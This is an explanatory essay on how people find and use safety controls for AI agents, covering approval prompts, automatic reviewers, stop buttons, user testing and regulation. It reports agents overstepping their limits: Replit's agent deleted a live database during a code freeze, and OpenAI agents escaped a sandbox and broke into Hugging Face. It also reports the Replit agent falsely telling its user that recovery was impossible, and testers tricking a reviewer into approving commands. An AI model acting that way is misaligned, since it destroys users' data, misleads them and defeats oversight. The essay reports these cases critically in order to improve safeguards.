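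The comparison may well overstate the reviewer's advantage over the testers. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and people probably look harder at a command that could wipe out their own project. Anthropic also makes the product that performed better. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Still, even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve about six in ten.

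Many users avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let it run almost any code without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

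These settings are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because people went to some trouble to get rid of the prompts. Some had good reason to. For example, a developer who runs the agent on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it risks little by letting it act without approval.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. About 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.

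Anthropic interpreted the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check every step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work, monitor it and step in when it goes wrong. On its own, the first trend looks like inattention, with people tiring of the prompts and turning them off.

Some of the rise in interruptions would have happened even if people had become less careful. In Manual mode, a user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt. Without prompts, she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users overrule the agent fewer times in total.

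This can't easily account for the whole rise, though. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate with automatic approval and another without it, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without. A difference that large is possible but seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledged, or have become quicker to see when Claude has misunderstood.

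Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. Users who interrupt are watching the agent, but they might not recognise a dangerous command.

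The records also can't show whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns, because a user who watched closely and saw nothing wrong leaves the same trace as one who was away from the screen. The published trends don't show whether the people who turned on automatic approval were the ones who interrupted more.

The experienced users were also an unusual group. The study, published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. That group excludes people who tried Claude Code and gave up. Claude Code also started everyone in Manual mode at the time, so some of the move to automatic approval may reflect people finding the setting they had wanted from the beginning.

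Both readings are probably true of some users. The test with the swapped commands is the stronger evidence about prompts, and it suggests that people often don't read the ones they still see. The usage data indicates that many experienced users still supervise, at least in software, where they can run the result to see whether it works. Anthropic cautioned that the same shift might be slower or take a different form in fields where work is harder to check.

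### Handing the decision to a reviewer

Both companies responded to approval fatigue by asking users fewer questions. Plan mode replaces many small decisions with a single larger one. Anthropic introduced it partly because users who see repeated prompts "sometimes tune them out".

Automatic reviewers can reduce the number of approval prompts users face. Trębacz and colleagues gave an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three and would have been much less likely to read each one.

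The reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI's missed nearly 10% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, and testers tricked it into approving commands. Anthropic found that in most of its own reviewer's misses, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some work is not permission to overwrite its history.

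Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference supports the change, but people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't, and flagged sessions are not typical.

When auto mode launched in March 2026, users had to choose it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and on all plans by November. This is an improvement in one respect, because the reviewer now protects people who have never heard of it.

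Manual mode is now the setting that people need to know about. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on, but somebody who started using Claude Code in November would have to learn that they could do this. In a terminal, a notice about auto mode appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in it by default. After that, the status bar shows which mode is on.

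### The rollback that an agent called impossible

A user who doesn't know whether a mistake can be undone may ask the agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, did so in July 2025 after Replit's agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything.

According to Lemkin, quoted in LatestLY, the agent told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that restoring his was "impossible in this case". It also said it had destroyed every version. Lemkin then tried the rollback, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options.

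Replit's documentation could have shown that the agent was wrong. The Stack quotes a passage that listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. But the next sentence described the rollback as affecting the "development environment". Lemkin had lost a production database, which holds an app's live data, so even a careful reader might have been unsure whether a rollback would restore it.

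Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to SFist (2025), he offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback. Fortune also listed a new planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases may be the most valuable of these changes, because it protects even users who don't know about it.

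The agent may have been wrong about the rollback because the model had no information about it. A language model answers from its training and from whatever text the software gives it, and the rollback was part of the software around the model. The model could still answer confidently, just as it could tell Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", a remark reported by Tom's Hardware.

The agent also lacked the independence that process engineers require, because its own mistake had caused the problem. An agent that has just misread its instructions is unlikely to judge reliably whether the damage is permanent.

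If an agent wrongly says that deleted data can't be recovered, the user may give up on data that still exists. If rebuilding a database would take 100 hours and trying the rollback takes ten minutes, the rollback is worth trying if it has more than a 1 in 600 chance of working, provided that it can't make things worse. So it makes sense for a user to try recovery or check with the company before accepting an agent's word that it is impossible.

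An agent can be a very good way to discover controls, because a user can describe what she wants in her own words without knowing what the developers called it. Claude Code's /update-config command, for example, lets people describe a change to their settings and have Claude make it. One bad answer from Replit's agent in 2025 doesn't show how often today's agents get such questions wrong. It makes sense to ask an agent whether a control might exist, and to check the product's menu or documentation before concluding that it doesn't.

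### Learning the controls from the documentation

Anthropic's *Commands* lists more than 100 commands for Claude Code in alphabetical order, so /stickers, which orders stickers, comes just before /stop, which stops a background session.

Few people will read the whole list, but they may not have to. Typing a slash opens a menu of commands, so users can recognise the right one without having to remember it. The menu also accepts some alternative names, so somebody who types /undo, for example, will find /rewind.

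The menu leaves out a few commands until the user types their full names. The ones marked as hidden are for diagnosing memory problems and setting up cloud services, so hiding them does little harm to safety. Making a control hard to find can even be sensible if the control removes protection. For instance, the bypassPermissions mode appears in the Shift+Tab cycle only after the user has enabled it through a start-up option or a setting.

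Claude Code also leaves out commands that a user's plan or computer doesn't support. A user who types one anyway will usually see "Unknown command", the same message that follows a spelling mistake, so she can't tell whether to check her spelling or stop looking. That is still better than getting no message at all, as OpenClaw's users did when a stop phrase differed slightly from those on the list.

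Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, has a rule much like OpenClaw's original one. A user can restart a stuck session by mentioning Claude and typing "!restart", but any extra words turn the message into an ordinary prompt, according to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*. The "!mute" command stops Claude from replying in a thread until someone mentions it directly there, so a colleague who mentions Claude to ask it to stay quiet will unmute it.

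The /stop command does different things in different agents. In OpenClaw, it ends the agent's current run. In Codex, it ends commands running in the background, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. In Claude Code, it stops a background session, whereas /exit only disconnects the user and leaves the session running. A person who switches from one agent to another could type /stop and get a different result from the one they expected.

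Whether a command takes effect immediately can also depend on when the user types it. If a user types a command while Claude is working, Claude Code usually holds it until the turn ends, with exceptions such as /status and /tasks. Codex makes /plan unavailable during a task. These rules prevent some confusion, but a user may first learn of them while trying to intervene.

Users also have to keep up with changes. In December 2025, Codex's command list included /approvals, which set what the agent could do without permission. By the following May, /permissions had replaced it and /undo was gone. Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026, and by November its documentation referred to version 2.1.302. Most of those updates probably did not affect safety, but users would have to read the release notes to know which ones did.

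In Claude Code's settings files, the value for Manual mode is still "default", although Manual mode is no longer the default. Anyone who sets the mode to "default" expecting the mode Anthropic recommends will get Manual mode and its approval prompts instead.

Each change to a product makes some existing knowledge of it wrong, including advice on forums and anything an AI model learned about the product in training. A person who learned /undo in December is worse off than a newcomer if she lets Codex take a risk because she thinks she can still reverse it. Frequent changes can still make a product safer, and it would be a mistake to keep an unreliable undo command just because people know its name.

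### Privacy, memory and parental controls

Some safety settings affect what a chatbot keeps or whom it talks to. Claude Code users on individual paid plans can review their privacy choices with /privacy-settings. Claude Code also has a /memory command for controlling what it remembers, and Codex has /memories. ChatGPT's parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts.

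Neither company's documentation gives figures for how many people know about or use these settings, and Anthropic's usage data covers approvals and interruptions instead. Awareness could be low, given that the Facebook users were all wrong about at least one of their own settings, but people use chatbots differently, so the Facebook percentage can't be applied to them.

Counting how many people had changed a setting would not show how many knew about it, because some will have looked at it and kept the default. A survey on parental controls would have to ask parents and teenagers separately, because a parent may believe the controls are on when the teenager is using a different account.

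## Designing, testing and requiring controls that people can find

When users don't know about a safety control, a company can often help them more by reducing what they have to do than by explaining the control again, though explaining is the simplest response. The table lists remedies, starting with those that require the least of users, and applies each to an AI agent that sorts email.

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Example for an email agent |
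|---|---|---|
| Remove the danger | Nothing | The agent has no permission to delete messages |
| Act automatically | Nothing | The software halts the agent once it has deleted 20 messages in a minute |
| Put the control where people already reach | Whatever they would have tried first | Any message sent while the agent is working pauses it |
| Label the control in a standard way | Recognise the label | Every company's agent has the same stop symbol in the same corner |
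| Prompt at the right moment | Read the prompt and answer it | After a large deletion, the screen offers to undo it |
| Train | Remember the training | The user practises stopping the agent on an invented inbox |
| Document | Read the page, remember it and find the control | A help page lists the stop commands |

A company can use several of these at once, and the first is not always the best. For example, an agent that can't delete anything is little use to someone who wants her inbox emptied.

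### Protection that asks nothing of the user

Some designs remove most of a danger and keep most of the benefit. For example, the agent could move unwanted messages to a folder it cannot empty, and the email service could empty the folder after 30 days. The owner would then have a month to notice a mistake, and she would not need to know any stop command.

Chemical plants have long had automatic stops. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes how valves bring a plant to a safe state when sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a threshold. A loss of power commonly has the same effect. An agent's software could likewise halt the agent whenever it loses contact with its owner's phone.

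But designers can set thresholds only for the dangers they have thought of. A limit on deletions would not stop an agent from forwarding one confidential message to the wrong person. Attackers can also target the protection itself. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, written to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

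AI agents have already escaped from an automatic safeguard. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test sandbox onto the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face's defences worked as a second layer of protection because they did not depend on the sandbox.

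These failures are a good reason to keep a manual stop as well as the automatic ones. However, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard usually known as ISO 13850, forbids machinery designers from using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

### What the emergency-stop standard requires

ISO 13850 covers the colour, position and behaviour of emergency stops on machines. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a company that makes the switches, quotes many of the standard's clauses. The table gives the main rules on behaviour, with an equivalent for AI agents that is not part of the standard.

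| Rule for machines | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| A single human action starts the stop | One tap or one word is enough, and no box asks "Are you sure?" |
| The stop works at all times and overrides other functions | It works while a long command is running |
| The machine stays stopped until somebody resets it, and resetting does not restart it | A scheduled task or a new email can't set the agent going again |
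| The stop covers the whole machine, or people can see which part it covers | It also ends helper agents and background processes, or lists what is still running |
| People can tell a working stop device from an inactive one | The button changes when the phone loses contact with the computer running the agent |
| Nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing | Stopping doesn't discard finished work |

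In February 2026, OpenClaw met the first of these rules only for users who typed exactly the right word. It may not have met the fourth, because a stop phrase could leave background processes running.

An agent's on-screen button could not comply with the machinery rules. According to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?*, a touchscreen may not serve as an emergency-stop device. An owner could still add a physical stop by plugging the agent's computer into a switched socket, but cutting the power can damage files and won't stop work the agent has started on other computers.

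The standard requires a red button, on a yellow background where practicable, and neither should carry text or symbols. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, American and European standards agree on the colours, and the American one reserves the combination for emergency stops. IDEC explains that a worker might hesitate over a word she can't read, and even people who can read it probably react faster to colour. That is plausible, but IDEC offers no experiment to support it.

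A button without a label works only where people have already learned what its colour or symbol means. AI agents have no such convention, and the command /stop does different things in different products. For now, makers of AI agents therefore need to put a word beside the symbol. Blind users need a text label anyway, because a screen reader can't read out a colour.

ISO 13850 calls for an emergency stop at each operator's station, unless a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and wherever else the assessment identifies a need, such as at entrances and exits. Hand-operated stops should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, where the operator "and others who could need to actuate them" can reach them. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an operator's station is any device or app from which someone can give it instructions. Summer Yue could instruct her agent from her phone,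 but she had to run to a computer to stop it.

Perez gives a hypothetical example of why people without an account also need to be able to stop a device. An agent lets a connected oven overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child. She could turn off the oven with a knob, but not with a control that requires a password.

Designers can also protect the controls that people already know, since a frightened user is likely to try those first. Huawei's policy forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

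### A marked button that nobody pressed

Even a well-placed and well-labelled control may go unused in an emergency. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes. Two of them briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

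Perez, who recounts the case, considers an escalator's stop button the simplest kind of emergency stop, because the danger is visible and anyone is allowed to press the button. The riders may not have noticed the button or understood how much danger McCluskey was in, and some may have doubted that they were allowed to press it. These problems have different remedies, and it isn't possible to tell from the video which explanation is right.

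The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign and the publicity about McCluskey's death may have helped, but different people were present, and two incidents are too few to tell.

Reminders and training can persuade people that they are allowed to act, which a label may not do. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that many employees will reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages them when they do. If a company tells staff to stop a misbehaving agent, then reprimands the first person who stops one needlessly, other staff will probably hesitate to intervene.

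For people using an agent at home, the most practical training may be a minute of practice during set-up. The agent would start working on invented files, and the user would have to stop it before continuing. She might forget the method within months, as hospital staff lose CPR skills, but she would at least have learned that a stop control exists. Later, if she typed "stop deleting my email" and the software could not determine what she meant, it could display a large button to stop the agent immediately.

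Documentation takes the most effort to use in an emergency, but companies still need to provide it. Administrators use it to plan, a friend may look up instructions on another device, and investigators need to know what the control was supposed to do.

### Accidental stops

An emergency stop button that is easier to find is also easier to press by mistake or as a prank. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

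ISO 13850 tells designers to prevent accidental presses of an emergency stop button mainly by where they place it, for example away from busy walkways. They may put a guard around the button only if it is necessary and other measures are not feasible. A guard makes accidental presses less likely but can also slow down someone who means to press the button.

The on-screen equivalent is to keep Stop away from the buttons people use constantly. OpenClaw's phone interface put Stop in the same place as Send, and people tapped it by mistake while typing. A confirmation box would prevent those mistakes but add a step to stopping the agent in a real emergency. Asking for confirmation makes more sense when the user restarts the agent, since she is no longer in a hurry.

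Designers can also make false stops less harmful. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts that slowed them gently within 60 inches. If an agent can resume exactly where it left off, an accidental stop delays its user by a few seconds, and the company has much less reason to hide the button.

### When stopping costs too much

A user may know about a stop, find it and still decide not to use it. Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because it can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so they let the process run or find a way around it.

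Suppose a user suspects that her agent is ruining work that would take eight hours to redo. If she would lose 30 minutes by stopping it completely, stopping saves time on average only if she has more than a 1 in 16 chance of being right. If she could pause the agent for ten seconds to check, pausing would save time on average if that chance were above 1 in 2,880. A quick pause therefore lets people act on a much weaker suspicion, even though they don't do this arithmetic in an emergency.

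Aviation offers a possible example. Pilots whose approach to the runway is unstable are supposed to break off the landing and try again, but Perez cites research showing that they do so only about 3% of the time. They may want to avoid the delay and extra fuel, and they may expect to land safely because they usually have before.

Herrmann proposes intervention as a third option between letting a system run and shutting it down. The user changes what the system does for a limited time or in a single case, while the system stays active in the background. She might pause it, take over from it, or alter one of its rules. He uses "intervenability" for a design that supports all the interventions a user could reasonably need, shows when each begins and ends, and lets her undo the effects of each one.

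His main example is the emergency braking system in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time, after which it would come back on and signal that it was active again.

An automatic return suits the truck because its braking system is a safety feature, and forgetting to turn it back on is dangerous. But if a user paused an agent that was deleting files and it resumed automatically, it could delete more before she reached her computer. For a pause meant to prevent harm, the safer model is ISO 13850's rule that a machine stays stopped until somebody resets it.

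The evidence for intervenability is still thin. Herrmann based his six levels of intervention, ranked by mental effort, on a psychological theory and did not test them. He also knows of no complete interface of this kind that researchers could study. His argument that people avoid expensive stops is easier to accept than any particular design.

### One button on a crowded screen

Offering several kinds of intervention could make a control harder to find. A screen with separate buttons for pausing, slowing, isolating, redirecting and ending an agent would force a frightened user to compare them. However, some designers want graduated responses. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework whose "containment ladder" runs from limiting how often an agent uses its tools to shutting it down permanently.

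Designers could reconcile this with ISO 13850's single action by showing one button that pauses everything at once. After the user presses it and has time to read, the screen can offer to resume, undo the last actions or end the task. An automatic system could still use the finer steps of IBM's ladder, since the risk of confusion among five options applies only to people.

Pausing everything isn't always safe, though. Perez points out that an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. An agent halfway through moving money between two accounts may also need to finish or reverse the transfer before it stops. The software should handle this automatically, because a user who has to work out whether it is a good moment to press the button may press it too late.

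Permanent space on the screen should go first to controls that people need within seconds. An undo button can appear just after a deletion and disappear later. Privacy settings can stay in a menu if people can search for them in their own words. Giving all controls equal prominence will probably make the urgent ones harder to find.

### Staging an emergency

A company can test whether people find a control by putting them in a realistic emergency without telling them about the control. It could run this test with an email agent, for example.

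1. The company recruits people who resemble its customers and have not used the agent before. It tells them that they will try out a new product, but doesn't mention the stop.
2. Each person receives an invented inbox and an ordinary task, such as finding the messages about a holiday booking.
3. At an unpredictable moment, the agent begins to delete messages that the person needs.
4. An observer records whether the person notices, what she tries first, whether she stops the agent and how long she takes. The observer gives no hints.
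5. Afterwards, the observer asks whether she believed she had stopped it. Someone who wrongly thinks she has succeeded will not try again.

The company has to set a time limit before the test begins, based on how quickly the agent could do serious harm. Someone who finds the button only after the agent has emptied the inbox has failed the test. The company also has to count people who never notice the deletions as failures, but it should report them separately because their problem needs a different remedy.

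The most useful result of testing a stop control may be what people try first. If a third of them type a sentence, the software should accept typed sentences as a way to stop the agent. If several close the app, closing it should stop the agent, or at least display a warning that the agent is still working.

Two more groups would help show why people fail. The company could tell one group about the stop a month beforehand and show the other where it is just before the task. If only the second group does well, people are forgetting the stop. If neither does well, the stop is probably hard to operate or the emergency is hard to notice. Each person can take the test only once, because someone who has seen the agent go wrong will expect it to happen again.

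The company also needs to measure accidental stops during ordinary use. If 300 hours pass without one, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one per 100 hours.

Herrmann considers intervention difficult to study in laboratory experiments because it deals with exceptional problems that researchers can't anticipate or systematically reproduce. This is a serious limit, but a company can reproduce emergencies that have already happened, such as mass deletion. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands shows that such experiments are feasible on a large scale.

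### How many people to test

Suppose the company wants to show that more than 90% of new users can stop the agent in time. Process engineers usually expect that success rate from trained operators. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance that 29 people in a row would all succeed would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If the true success rate were 90%, the chance of 29 successes in 29 trials would be less than 5%, so that result shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. With 28 out of 28, the chance would be about 5.2%, which is slightly too high.

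A good design can fail a test that requires a perfect score. The table gives some larger tests that provide the same confidence but allow one or two failures.

| Failures allowed | People needed | Chance of passing if the true success rate is 95% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

A control that works for 95% of people would fail the smallest test about three times in four. A company that expects its control to work for only slightly more than 90% of people needs to test far more people than these tests include.

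A good result from a small test can still leave a lot of doubt. If 24 out of 30 people stop the agent, the success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The control might fail about one user in ten, or more than one in three.

Showing that a control is bad takes fewer people. If only three out of ten stop the agent, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so the company can start on a new design without testing anyone else.

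The company must also choose the size of the test in advance and report every attempt. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, a company that runs the 29-person test ten times has about a 38% chance of at least one perfect score. The result also applies only to people like those who took part, so success among 29 programmers is little evidence that their parents would succeed.

### Frightening people on purpose

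People in a test know that nothing terrible will happen, so the company may want to put them under stress. US Army researchers led by Mitchell Berkun went much too far in an experiment published in 1962. They made soldiers believe their aircraft was about to crash-land, then tested their memory of emergency instructions. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow that now.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from deceiving participants about research that is reasonably expected to cause severe emotional distress. It permits some milder deception if the study is valuable, there is no workable alternative and the researchers explain the deception afterwards. A fake deletion in an invented inbox should be acceptable if participants agree beforehand that something unexpected may happen, can leave at any time and learn the truth straight after. The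 company running the test should not pretend to delete a participant's real family photographs.

Mild pressure may be enough in a test. The company could offer a bonus that appears to shrink with every lost message, then pay everyone in full. Landman's pilots missed steps when they were surprised, even without much extra anxiety, so surprise can reveal some of the important weaknesses.

A test in calm conditions can show that a control is too hard to find. If people search for an emergency stop for two minutes in a quiet room and can't find it, they are unlikely to find it faster when frightened. Success in the quiet room is weaker evidence that they would find it in an emergency, because fear might narrow their attention.

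### What current rules and proposals ask for

Some AI systems have no stop control for users to find. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an agent, they usually lacked the technical means. For fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions, they more often lacked the legal authority. Incident reports can't show how often stops fail in general, but it makes sense for a law to begin by requiring that a stop exist.

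Perez surveyed 40 sets of AI rules and policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements for a stop control.

The European Union's AI Act has one of the clearest requirements for safety controls. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and policing, and those built into products such as medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these systems must have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. People must also be able to interrupt a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state.

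Article 13 requires clear and comprehensive instructions, in the European Commission's summary, *Article 13*. These must cover the oversight measures, according to the text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out.

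None of these requirements applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that tidies a personal inbox would probably not count as high-risk.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators a basis for rejecting a stop control that users can't find. But the article sets no success rate and doesn't require companies to test the control with users. Technical standards could add such a test. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

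The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, is a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, including Summer Yue. It is not binding. A companion report sets out principles for managing agents. Under the principle of interruptibility, operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The report recommends that developers build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, which would make them out-of-band stops.

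The principle goes further than Article 14 on what a stop must do, since it includes reversing the agent's actions. However, it doesn't address whether operators know about the controls or can find them. It comes closest when it refers to a Chinese framework that calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agents for *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and identified six interface features that governments could regulate, including ways to interrupt an agent or take over from it. They want the options for viewing and editing an agent's memory to be easy to find, and suggest regulating the number of clicks it takes to reach them. They also want outside evaluators to check that each required feature is present and works as expected.

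| Rule or proposal | Must a control exist? | Must somebody document it? | Must somebody show that people can use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Covered by Article 14 | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Covered by Article 13 | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no user test |
| Singapore Consensus, on interruptibility | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
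| Feng and colleagues | Proposed | They want it visible in the interface instead | Partly, through outside evaluators and studies of the effects on users |

Limiting the number of clicks it takes to reach a control would be easy to enforce but might not make the control easy to find. On Instagram, people had far more trouble finding one setting than another that was the same number of taps away.

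### Would detailed rules freeze poor designs?

Companies can reasonably object that a law describing today's buttons would prevent better ones. Detailed rules can stay in force for years. ISO 13850 was not revised between 2006 and 2015, and according to IDEC, it did not allow guards around emergency stops until the 2015 revision, even where people kept pressing them by accident. Agents change far faster than factory machines, and a rule about where the stop button goes would not help someone who talks to her agent through a loudspeaker.

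Interface rules can also backfire. A law that required a warning before every risky action could give people more prompts that they approve without reading. Feng and colleagues suggest learning from European privacy rules, under which websites began to show consent banners, and want regulators to test the effects of new rules on real users.

Regulators can avoid much of this by requiring a result instead of a design. A rule could require that at least 90% of people who have never been told about the stop can halt the agent within a set time, and leave the company to decide how. The company could then adopt a better design without waiting for the law to change. However, it might have to repeat the test after each major redesign, which would be expensive, especially for small developers. Companies might also choose easy scenarios or unusually capable volunteers, so an independent evaluator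 should run the test.

Some features of controls are worth standardising in detail because they work only if every company implements them the same way. Workers recognise a red button on a yellow background as an emergency stop because manufacturers all use the same colours. For agents, a short list of standards might be enough. The word "stop", sent by itself, would halt any agent and everything it had started, and a standard symbol would do the same on any screen. People who had learned to stop one agent would know how to stop others, and companies would lose very little freedom.
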